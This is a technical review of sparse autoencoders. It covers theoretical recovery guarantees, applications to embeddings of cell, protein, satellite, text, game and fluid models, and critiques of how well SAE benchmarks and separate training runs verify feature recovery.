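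Under another of their theorems, the true directions are still optimal for less sparse features if those directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, but the activations can be wrong. In the triangle, true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give activations of 0.3, 0 and 0. The encoder causes only part of this error, because the embedding doesn't determine the original values. But a search for the sparsest non-negative code would find two of the three features, returning 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The theorem is also not quite exact for a triangle, because slightly larger weights reduce the error when features occur together, as in the earlier calculation with a gain of 1.06.

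Cui and colleagues then compare the loss on the embedding with the loss one would like to minimise, the squared error of the activations themselves. If W contains the true directions and e is the vector of activation errors, the first minus the second is

eᵀ(WᵀW − I)e

This is zero when the directions are at right angles. When they overlap, errors in the activations can cancel out in the embedding. The proposed remedy gives each coordinate of the embedding its own weight in the loss, with smaller weights for coordinates that mix more features. Since nobody knows how much a real coordinate mixes features, the simulation used the coordinate's variance instead. When features were common, the weighted autoencoder came closer to their true values than the unweighted one and reconstructed the embeddings about as well.

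The weights depend on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in many embeddings. If every coordinate has the same variance, the weights are all equal and the method changes nothing. Reweighting also can't restore strengths that have cancelled out in the embedding.

### A guarantee for training

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a training procedure finds the true directions. They first show when the features are identifiable. Each embedding must contain at most a small, fixed number of features, with non-negative strengths that are not too weak on average. The directions must be nearly at right angles, and features must rarely occur together. Specifically, for any two of n features, the share of one's occurrences that also contain the other must be far below 1/√n. Any other dictionary that meets these conditions then matches the true one, except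 that it may split a feature into several.

The training theorem also assumes that the directions are random, all features are roughly equally common, every latent has the same fixed negative bias, and the outputs are so small that latents don't affect one another's training. Under these assumptions, with enough latents, each feature gets at least one latent whose direction approaches the feature's within a fixed number of steps.

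For 256 features with three active at equal strength, and latents that fire on 1% of inputs, the formula gives about 256 million latents. The theorem relies on each feature having a latent that happens to start close to it. In normal training, once a latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction contains that feature, and the remaining error pushes other latents towards other features.

Chen and colleagues' simulation used only 2,048 latents for 256 features in 48 dimensions. As the theory predicts, recovery fell sharply as the rate of co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%. When all latents shared one target for how often they fired, recovery also dropped significantly once the rarer half of the features occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the more common half. Giving groups of latents different targets reduced this problem.

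SynthSAEBench shows that these conditions are not necessary. With 16,384 features, the limit on co-occurrence is 0.8%, but the benchmark's most common features have base rates of up to 40%, and a child feature never occurs without its parent. Matryoshka autoencoders still reached an F1 of 0.88 on this benchmark.

### Which assumptions are real embeddings likely to break?

Across the positive results, recovery is easiest when few features are active, their directions interfere little, and they occur in varied combinations. Real embeddings probably violate several of the detailed assumptions behind these results.

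| Assumption | Needed by | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, or a small fixed number, active at a time | Cui and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | For two language models, probes worked best at an L0 of about 200 |
| Features that occur independently or rarely together | Cui and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Many concepts form hierarchies, such as commas and punctuation |
| Similar frequencies | Cui and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Words and latents both have long tails of rare cases |
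| Almost perfect reconstruction | Nelson and colleagues | Their best autoencoder for a small language model left an error of 0.15 on embeddings of length 1 |
| Directions that interfere little | all three | Nobody knows the true directions |

The theorems also assume that sparsity is set suitably. If L0 is too low, a mixed dictionary can have the lowest reconstruction error, as the earlier simulations showed.

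### What an optimal dictionary looks like when the data are not sparse sums

Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, whatever process produced the data. The analysis covers dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, non-negative activations and an ideal encoder. The main condition compares the angle between two latents with how they behave when one is off.

In an optimal dictionary, the activations of any two latents i and j limit the cosine between their decoder columns. If j's activations are shifted to have mean zero and scaled so that their lowest value is −1, the negative of the cosine must lie within the range they cover on inputs where i is off. If i is a parent feature and j is its child, j is always off when i is off, so that range is the single value −1 and the cosine must be 1. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have separate latents for "dog" and "labrador",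 where "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, unless their decoder columns point in the same direction.

Splitting and absorption both avoid the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive. A similar condition on the reconstruction error leads to hedging when "labrador" has no latent of its own.

Variables that are active most of the time cause a different distortion. If a variable is continuous and rarely at either extreme, the optimal solution uses two latents with opposite directions, one for values above the median and one for values below it. An on-off variable that is on 90% of the time gets a single latent that fires when the variable is off. The decoder bias supplies the "on" value, so the latent is needed for only 10% of inputs.

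Very wide dictionaries don't solve these problems. As in the comma example, the L1 penalty is lower when one latent points straight at an input than when two latents combine to reconstruct it. With enough latents, an optimal solution therefore has one for each direction from the decoder bias in which data points lie. If two features occur together in many different proportions, each proportion gives a different direction and can get its own latent, even though the data are exact sums of the two features.

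An optimal dictionary must satisfy Dorrell's conditions, but a dictionary that satisfies them may be neither optimal nor correct. In an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, none of about 14 million pairs of latents violated the conditions on data like its training data. This is consistent with successful optimisation, but it doesn't show that the latents are features of the model.

### Variables mixed non-linearly

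All the recovery guarantees above assume that the embedding is a weighted sum of fixed directions. If an unknown non-linear process mixes the variables, no method can identify them from the data alone. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that for any set of independent variables, there are other sets that mix those variables but produce exactly the same distribution of data.

Even unlimited data may not reveal which variables generated it. For example, two independent variables might each follow the same bell curve around zero. Plotted as points in a plane, their distribution looks the same in every direction from the centre. Twisting the plane around its centre, so that points further out turn through a larger angle, therefore leaves the distribution unchanged. The twisted coordinates are again independent and follow the same bell curve, but each depends on both original variables.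 Undoing the twist and then applying the original mixing turns these new variables into exactly the same data.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues write the embedding as f(g(z)), where g turns the variables z into data and f is the trained network. The linear theory applies only if f undoes the non-linear part of g, so that f(g(z)) is close to Az + b for some fixed matrix A and vector b. Otherwise, identifying the variables requires further assumptions or information, such as labels for some inputs.

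## What do sparse autoencoders find in the embeddings of real models?

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of cells, proteins, texts, satellite images and game positions. The true generative variables are usually unknown, so researchers compare the latents with the information they do have, such as gene databases, land-cover maps or the discs on a game board. The results can support three claims: that a latent correlates with an existing label, that it points to something nobody has labelled yet, or that changing it changes the model's output predictably. None of these implies the others. For example, a latent can track a label closely without affecting the model's output.

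### Latents for cell types

Schuster calls a latent local if it is significantly more active in one cell type than in all the others, and global otherwise. Of the 5,318 live latents in the autoencoder for multiDGD's bone marrow embeddings, 908 are local and 4,410 are global. Most of the local ones are most active in monocytes, a kind of white blood cell, or in cells developing into red blood cells.

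Training with three random seeds gave nearly the same number of local latents each time, about 914 on average. The proportions are therefore stable, but the three runs may not have found the same latents. Testing this would require matching the decoder columns of different runs.

Local latents are also fairly easy to get, because the embeddings are strongly organised by cell type. A latent here fires on one side of a flat boundary, so any boundary that cuts off one cluster of cells gives a local latent. One could search for such a boundary directly by training a linear classifier on the cell-type labels.

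### Steering cells towards red blood cells

To find a latent that represents red blood cell development, Schuster selected those whose average activation was higher in the red blood cell line than in other cell types and rose at every stage from stem cell to the final stage. Forty-four latents met both criteria. Schuster inspected their activations, then raised each latent to its maximum in stem cells to see which moved the embeddings furthest towards mature red blood cells. Latent 2306 was the most promising.

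Schuster then steered four cell types by setting this latent to its maximum and decoding the changed activations into new embeddings. multiDGD predicted gene expression from the old and new embeddings, and a statistical test identified the genes whose expression differed. Schuster looked these genes up in the Gene Ontology (GO), a database that groups genes by biological process and function.

| Cells steered | Some of the processes linked to the changed genes |
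|---|---|
| Blood stem cells | carbon dioxide transport |
| Proerythroblasts (early red blood cells) | carbon dioxide and oxygen transport, red blood cell development |
| Natural killer cells | carbon dioxide and oxygen transport, regulation of cell killing |
| CD8+ T cells | signalling by chemokines and by calcium |

Schuster concludes that the latent represents a general concept, involving gas transport and ion balance, that matters both for making red blood cells and for killing infected cells. A simpler explanation for most of the table is that steering moves every embedding in the same direction, towards the red blood cells. A natural killer cell moved that way would get a higher predicted level of haemoglobin, and the haemoglobin genes belong to the GO terms for both oxygen and carbon dioxide transport. This explanation fits the T cells less well, although Schuster used a stricter filter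 for them.

The shift in stem cells is weak evidence because Schuster chose the latent for that effect. The results in natural killer and T cells are more informative because those cells played no part in the choice. The paper doesn't compare the latent with a simple steering direction, the average embedding of mature red blood cells minus that of stem cells. If that direction changed the same genes, the autoencoder would have added little.

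### Annotating every latent with scFeatureLens

Studying thousands of latents by hand takes too long, so Schuster built scFeatureLens, a four-step pipeline that takes about 30 seconds per latent.

1. It splits the cells by activation. The "high" group contains the cells in the top 1% of the latent's activations, and the "low" group contains up to 1,000 cells in which the latent is off.
2. It tests every gene for a difference in predicted expression between the two groups, using a t-test corrected for the number of genes.
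3. It tests sets of genes. For every GO term with 20 to 500 genes in the data, a binomial test checks whether the genes that differ include more of the term's genes than expected by chance. A second test checks whether the term's genes rank unusually high or low by size of change.
4. It records the terms with a p-value below 0.01.

For multiDGD, 4,374 of the 5,318 live latents (82%) received at least one GO term. They received 2,499 different terms in total, and the average latent had about 96.

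The pipeline applies loose criteria at several points. It first counts a gene as different only if its corrected p-value is below 10⁻⁵ and its expression at least doubles or halves. If no gene qualifies, it raises the p-value limit to 0.05 and ignores the size of the change. It also tests multiDGD's predictions, which lack much of the random noise of real measurements, so small differences become significant more easily. If each latent goes through at least 2,499 independent tests with a threshold of 0.01, about 25 terms per latent should pass by chance. The real number may be lower, because 18% of the live latents received no term.

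Even a correct annotation is weaker evidence than a match with a variable's true values, because it shows only that certain genes differ between cells where the latent is strongest and cells where it is off. Some terms applied to more than 2,500 latents, nearly half of the live ones, so they can't identify any single latent.

### The same cells in Geneformer

Schuster repeated the analysis with Geneformer, a much larger model trained on more varied cells. Geneformer represents each bone marrow cell with 896 numbers. In an autoencoder with 10,000 latents, 7,073 were live, and 5,290 of those (75%) received GO terms. Only 409 were local. All 2,499 terms from multiDGD appeared again, along with 97 new ones.

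Individual latents agreed much less than the overall overlap in terms suggests. Schuster paired the latents of the two autoencoders one to one and scored each pair by the number of GO terms they shared, divided by the number of terms that either had. The average score was 0.16. At that score, two latents with the average number of terms, 96 and 49, would share about 20. Some overlap would occur by chance, since common terms apply to many latents and the matching procedure selects the best pairs.

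The score may be low because the two models represent different information about the same cells. Their autoencoders also had very different expansion factors, 500 for multiDGD and about 11 for Geneformer. For these reasons, the low score doesn't show that either autoencoder is wrong. Schuster suggests that the models share a broad structure while individual latents serve different purposes.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports a larger analysis of Geneformer and another single-cell model, scGPT, covering more than 107,000 latents across 30 layers. Between 29% and 59% of the latents matched entries in five biological databases. That is lower than Schuster's 75%, but match rates depend on the databases and thresholds used, so they can't be used to rank autoencoders. The abstract also reports that singular value decomposition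 (SVD) misses 99.8% of the latents. This doesn't by itself show a large advantage over SVD, which returns so few directions that many latents in a much wider dictionary would match none of them, even if the dictionary were random.

### Proteins, genomes and satellite images

Other studies have compared latents with existing labels in a range of models. Their autoencoders differ greatly in size and sparsity.

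| Model | What one embedding represents | Dimensions | Latents | Active on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multiDGD | a bone marrow cell | 20 | 10,000 | 186 |
| ESM2-650M | a position in a protein | 1,280 | 40,960 | 46 |
| AlphaEarth | a 10-metre patch of land | 64 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Tessera | a 10-metre patch of land | 128 | 1,024 | 16 |
| OthelloGPT | a point in a board game | 512 | 8,192 | about 220 |
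| Walrus | a region of a simulated fluid | 2,816 | 22,528 | 32 |

*MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on the final embeddings of ESM2-650M, a language model trained on protein sequences. Proteins contain short functional patterns called motifs, such as places where other molecules attach. A motif usually covers several neighbouring positions, so the paper adds a term to the loss that encourages each latent to have similar activations at nearby positions.

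They tested the latents on 270 known motifs and scored each motif by the AUROC of its best latent. This is the probability that the latent is more active at a random position inside the motif than at a random position outside it, counting ties as half. The median was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard sparse autoencoder without the extra term. Both autoencoders had an L0 of about 46 active latents per position, so the gain did not come from a difference in L0.

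A motif position where the latent is off can at best tie with positions outside the motif. The latent's AUROC therefore can't exceed 0.5 plus half the share of motif positions on which it fires, so a score of 0.88 requires it to fire on at least 76% of them. But a latent with a high AUROC can still fire mostly outside the motif. In a protein of 500 positions with a five-position motif, for example, a latent that fires on 76% of the motif and, more weakly, on 5% of the other positions has an AUROC of 0.87, although 87% of its firings are outside the motif.

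One latent matched 17 different motifs, all at the same end of the protein chain, the C-terminus. It fired in 96% of proteins with known motifs there, but also in 39% of randomly chosen proteins. It apparently represents something these motifs have in common rather than any particular motif. Other motifs had several matching latents each, and only 47 of the 114 motifs with an AUROC above 0.9 had just one.

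*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compares sparse autoencoder latents with simpler methods on embeddings from two models, AlphaEarth and Tessera. Each model turns a year of satellite observations into one embedding for every 10-metre patch of land. With 16 active latents, the best autoencoders explained 97% of the variance for AlphaEarth and 92% for Tessera, compared with 70% and 52% for the first 16 principal components.

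Benson and colleagues then compared individual latents with 14 maps of land cover and similar properties, sorting the maps' classes into 20 groups such as water and cropland. They counted a match if the AUROC was at least 0.65, or if the latent's inactivity identified the class equally well. A typical AlphaEarth dimension matched 12 groups and a typical principal component matched nine, while 88% of the latents matched at most one.

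This seems to show that the latents are much closer to single concepts, but 80% of them matched no group. To reach an AUROC of 0.65, a latent generally has to fire on at least 30% of a group's pixels, and the average latent fires on only 1.6% of all pixels. Benson and colleagues conclude that the low counts result from sparsity. An autoencoder with random, untrained decoder directions did just as well on this measure.

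They also picked the most specific latent and the most specific original dimension for each group. The original dimensions detected their groups better, with an average AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.75 for the latents, but were less specific, responding to more of the other groups.

A supervised classifier also beat a latent in a test on bacterial DNA. The developers of Evo 2, a language model for genomes, had reported a latent that responds to prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. In *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, this latent worked well in some genomes but was noisy in others. Its average score was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier based on Evo 2. That is a fairly good result for a latent trained without prophage labels, but the classifier is the better choice when labels are available.

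### Text embeddings

Charles O'Neill, Christine Ye and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to text embeddings in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Later work has concentrated on search. A dense retriever represents queries and documents as embeddings and returns the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's, but people can't tell from the embeddings why a document matched.

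*Xetrieval* (2026) describes a TopK autoencoder trained on query and document embeddings together, so that both use the same latents. A language model reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description of it. These descriptions are used to explain why a query and a document match. As with scFeatureLens, the descriptions depend mostly on the strongest activations. A latent whose top texts are all about football may also respond weakly to many other subjects.

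*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) measures how well search still works when a retriever called SimLM uses reconstructed embeddings. This test is more relevant to users than squared error because it shows whether the autoencoder has kept the information that determines the ranking. But, like explained variance, it doesn't show whether each latent has a single meaning.

According to its full title, *Latent Terms* (2026) shows that dense retrievers contain a vocabulary ready for BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. Latents take the place of words, and they don't need to match any true variable for the search to work. It is enough that related texts activate the same latents and unrelated texts don't, even if no latent has a clear meaning.

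### Games and fluids, where some variables are known

Board games offer a middle ground between simulations and real data. A network learns from records of games, so nobody chooses how it represents the board, but researchers can reconstruct the exact position at every move. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used chess and Othello in this way, with variables such as whether a knight is on a particular square. Some early results were discouraging, such as Robert Huben and colleagues' 2024 report, *Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*.

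*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight autoencoder designs on embeddings from a layer in the second half of OthelloGPT, a network trained on 20 million artificial Othello games. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states (empty, current player's disc or opponent's disc), which gives 192 on-off variables. As in Nanda and colleagues' earlier tests, a linear classifier could identify each square's state with 99% accuracy, so the embeddings contain almost all of this information.

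The autoencoders varied much more. Cao and colleagues chose versions with similar L0 values, between 184 and 260, but the autoencoders' F1 scores for reconstructing the board ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. An autoencoder's design and training therefore matter a great deal, even when the model, number of latents and approximate sparsity are the same.

The board is an unusual target for a sparse method because every square has exactly one state, so 64 of the 192 variables are on at any time. That is a third of them, about as dense as the regulators in Schuster's simulation. The embedding also has 512 dimensions, so the network could store all 192 variables without superposition. Good scores here therefore don't show that an autoencoder could separate thousands of overlapping features.

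Cao and colleagues also tested whether latents help detect illegal moves. Without using labels, they measured how far the embedding moved from one turn to the next and looked for unusual changes. Here, too, the latents did better than the original embeddings but much worse than a method that used labels. The AUROC was about 0.68 on the original embeddings and about 0.75 on the latents of the best design, while a linear classifier trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 0.94 in a separate test.

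Physical simulations also come with known quantities. In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) trained a TopK autoencoder on the middle layer of Walrus, a model that predicts how fluids and similar systems change over time. For flows in which neighbouring streams slide past each other, they compared each latent's total activation over time with enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling.

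The best latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. To estimate chance correlations, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and took the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations, which was 0.30. About 2,250 latents (10%) exceeded this threshold, compared with about 225 expected by chance. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald took this as a sign that enstrophy does not distinguish well between latents.

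The shuffling probably also set the threshold too low. Enstrophy usually changes gradually during a simulation, and many latents may too. Any two quantities that steadily rise or fall over the same period are strongly correlated, even if they are otherwise unrelated, and shuffling removes that trend. When Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used the rate of change of enstrophy instead of enstrophy itself, the highest correlation was 0.50, barely above the chance threshold of 0.48.

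Some latents did not keep the same role in simulations with different physical settings. One covered a similar area in the first snapshot of two simulations, then disappeared from later snapshots of one of them. Others changed completely from one time step to the next. A latent that represents a physical quantity should keep tracking it when the settings change, so these latents are poor candidates.

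### Can latents reveal something new?

If labels exist, a supervised method usually works better than a sparse autoencoder. Kenny Peng and colleagues therefore titled their 2025 paper *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. But a discovery is harder to confirm than a match with a label, because it needs evidence that wasn't used to find or name the latent.

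Schuster's best candidates are three local latents for different types of B cell, a white blood cell that makes antibodies. Each latent separates a small group of cells from the rest of their type. For latent 1238, the genes that differed between the two groups included some involved in a chemical change associated with ageing cells. Schuster then looked for a second sign of ageing, DNA that is packed more tightly and therefore less accessible. Average accessibility was about 24% lower in the cells with the highest activations.

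This is the right kind of test, but the average seems to include RNA measurements as well as accessibility. It covers 129,921 columns of data, which is exactly the number of DNA regions (116,490) plus the number of genes (13,431). A lower average could therefore partly reflect lower gene expression. The high group also contained only 35 cells, and cells would also look less accessible if the experiment recovered less material from them. The latent may well mark a real group of ageing cells, but these problems weaken the evidence for it.

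Benson and colleagues looked for subtypes of vegetation that ordinary land-cover maps don't distinguish. They picked three latents that fire mainly on woody vegetation and examined the 2,000 places where each was most active. For one latent, 80% of these places had a tropical rainforest climate, and for another, 91% had a subarctic or continental climate. The autoencoder seemed to have separated different kinds of forest without any labels.

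The researchers then divided forest locations into compact regions at random. These regions agreed with the climate and vegetation maps about as well as the latents did, because nearby places tend to have similar climates. The latents may therefore represent parts of the world instead of types of forest. Benson and colleagues say that telling the difference would require data collected on the ground.

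### Do latents control the model?

The predictions for steered bone marrow cells showed that changing a latent can change a model's output. Hou and colleagues used this to improve predictions of how mutations affect a protein's stability. They used measurements of these effects to train a set of switches that control which latents contribute to the reconstructed embedding. The trained switches kept 1,404 of the 40,960 latents. On proteins not used in training, the median rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for ESM2 itself.

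The selected latents clearly contain information about stability. The autoencoder's contribution to the improvement is less clear, because the original ESM2 predictions did not use the stability measurements. Training similar switches on ESM2's own 1,280 dimensions would show how much the labels improve predictions without the autoencoder.

A test on AION-1, an astronomical model, does include such a baseline. The model estimates properties of galaxies from images and a mask that marks where the survey's software detected an object. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) shifted the mask by 25 pixels and left the image unchanged. The estimated brightness of a typical galaxy fell by 79%. Kendiukhov then tried to reverse the drop by adding a direction to the model's internal embeddings.

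The simplest direction was the average embedding with a correct mask minus the average with a shifted one. In one experiment, adding this direction restored 46% of the lost brightness, while a random direction of the same length restored 5%. A separate experiment compared this method with directions from 15 sparse autoencoders of different widths and sparsity levels. Of the 15, 13 did worse than the difference between averages, but the amount restored ranged from 26% to 75%, so testing only one autoencoder could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. Changing only the random seed altered the result by up to 18 percentage points, and autoencoders with better reconstructions were not reliably better at steering.

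Even when a latent affects a model's output, the model may be wrong about the world. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, switched off latents in Geneformer and scGPT and compared the effects with experiments that reduced the activity of genes in real cells. The direction of change agreed in 56.4% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing, so the latents were almost no help in predicting what would happen in a cell. Kendiukhov concludes that the models represent which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others.

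## Can recovery be checked when the true variables are unknown?

Computing an autoencoder's F1 or MCC against the true variables requires knowing those variables. When they are unknown, researchers use proxy metrics, such as how well a language model can describe the latents. These metrics also need to be tested on autoencoders whose recovery is already known. A good metric gives high scores to autoencoders that recover the true variables and low scores to those that don't, but several standard metrics fail this test.

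### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic data defeated three of four designs, also built autoencoders for real language models that are wrong on purpose. They trained them in the normal way, but restricted one part:

- **Fixed decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values.
- **Near-random decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
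- **Fixed encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. Besides explained variance, they used three proxies for recovery. For interpretability, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most strongly, and a second uses the description to guess which of 100 texts activate the latent. For sparse probing, they picked the latent that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately a classifier could distinguish the classes using only that latent. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both measures.

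Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The language model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The table shows BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
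|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Near-random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability (0.88 in the detailed results) and causal editing come from the near-random decoder, while the probing score comes from the fixed decoder. Neither baseline matches the trained autoencoders on every measure. Across both models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, so it would be more accurate to say that the baselines come close.

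The baselines are also not completely random, despite their names. The fixed decoder scored 0.69 using directions drawn with the same covariance as Gemma's embeddings, and 0.67 using uniformly random directions.

The near-random decoder can learn a good deal, because its directions can move part of the way towards a feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any random starting direction. However, if u is the random start and f is a feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8u + 0.6f is within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, far more than chance would give. Tightening the limit to 0.95 allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with such a feature. Under this tighter limit, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so the scores hardly depend on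 how closely single decoder directions can match a feature.

These measures therefore can't prove recovery. If a dictionary of random directions can score 0.69, a score of 0.72 doesn't show that another dictionary is right. The trained latents may still be right, because a measure this insensitive could also miss a large improvement. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their results a critique of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure.

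### Which half of the autoencoder does a benchmark test?

Each baseline still has one half that trains freely, and some measures depend only on that half. Interpretability and sparse probing scores use the latents' activations, which the encoder produces, so fixing the decoder can affect these scores only through what the encoder learns.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* directly checks benchmarks from SAEBench, the standard collection for sparse autoencoders, by damaging a trained Gemma Scope autoencoder in two ways, without retraining. One version has a shuffled decoder, so each latent adds some other latent's direction. The other has random weights, with a threshold chosen to keep L0 the same.

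| Benchmark | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sae-probes is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. SCR takes a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man, and tests whether switching off the latents for gender removes the bias. TPP switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and measures how much more this harms the classifier for that profession than the classifiers for other professions.

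Scores on the first three benchmarks do not change when every latent has the wrong direction, so anyone who wants to steer a model by adding a latent's direction cannot use them to check that direction. The scores do change when the weights are random, but an entirely untrained autoencoder still scores about 0.74 on both kinds of probing and 0.69 on interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues, who found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders produce seemingly meaningful latents even for language models whose own weights are random.

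The random-weights results are compatible with the strong scores of the frozen baselines. Training clearly helps, but training only half of the autoencoder gives most of the improvement on these benchmarks.

Causal editing does test the decoder, but its scale is misleading. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' runs on Llama, a fixed-decoder autoencoder explained none of the variance, and probing it did no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version, probably because half of the test checks that other facts stay intact, and an edit with no effect passes that half. On Llama and on layer 19 of Gemma, the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines' similar scores there mostly show that none of the autoencoders edited the model successfully. The only informative case is layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained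 autoencoder reached 0.72.

### Testing the benchmarks against known features

The same audit also tests sparse probing, SCR and TPP benchmarks on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. It builds an artificial version of each and checks whether it ranks 35 trained autoencoders in the same order as the true MCC and F1 do. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 the reverse. Benchmarks for interpretability and causal editing need real language, so nobody can test them this way.

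| Benchmark | Latents used or switched off | Rank correlation with MCC | Rank correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing for combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

Sparse probing tracks recovery best and also passes a negative control. The autoencoders have too few latents to cover the rarest features, and probing for those features individually correlated only weakly with MCC. TPP failed this control because it tracked MCC better for features outside the dictionary than for those inside it.

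SCR with ten latents also ranked a perfect autoencoder, which had the true directions and activations, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The perfect autoencoder may lose points because one latent fully represents the unwanted feature, so switching off ten removes nine that have little to do with it. SCR's ranking also depends heavily on the data. Its correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the benchmark with different feature frequencies or strengths.

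Even if a metric ranks autoencoders well, a high score on it doesn't prove recovery. With 16 latents, probing for single features was more than 99% accurate for almost every trained autoencoder, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A researcher who saw only the probing accuracy could not tell whether an autoencoder's MCC was near 0.56 or 0.79.

Noise also limits the benchmarks. The audit's five evaluations of one Gemma Scope autoencoder suggest that two single evaluations of single-latent probing must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoder and their fixed decoder differed by only 0.029, which also wasn't significant in their own test on three runs. The threshold for sae-probes is 0.004, so repeating the comparison with sae-probes would show much more clearly whether training the decoder improves probing.

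Even sae-probes does not reliably distinguish similar autoencoders. The audit compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained with three random seeds. On several benchmarks, including single-latent probing and TPP, a different variant scored best with each seed. SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents also got worse during training, while reconstruction error fell.

### Do separate training runs agree?

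Another approach avoids benchmarks altogether by comparing independent training runs. If two runs disagree, at least one has missed some of the true features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of different runs one to one. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 30% of latents were shared for an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for one with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run.

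Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or a higher k reduced it. Some of the unshared latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. Its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.10 and responded to word fragments. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a useful way of dividing up the embeddings, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

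Song and colleagues reply that much better agreement is possible. They compute the MCC between two trained dictionaries instead of between a dictionary and the ground truth, and report 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. They accept that perfect agreement on every latent is unlikely on real data, but argue that a useful decomposition is much more valuable scientifically if its parts are stable.

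The two results conflict less than they appear to. An average cosine of 0.80 can include many poor matches, and Song and colleagues compared only decoder directions, used half as many latents, and chose the settings that gave the most agreement. The results do conflict on designs. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity.

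Frequency explains part of the variation in both studies. In Song and colleagues' runs, the rarest latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, and the most common had an average of 0.96. A single run is therefore least reliable for rare variables.

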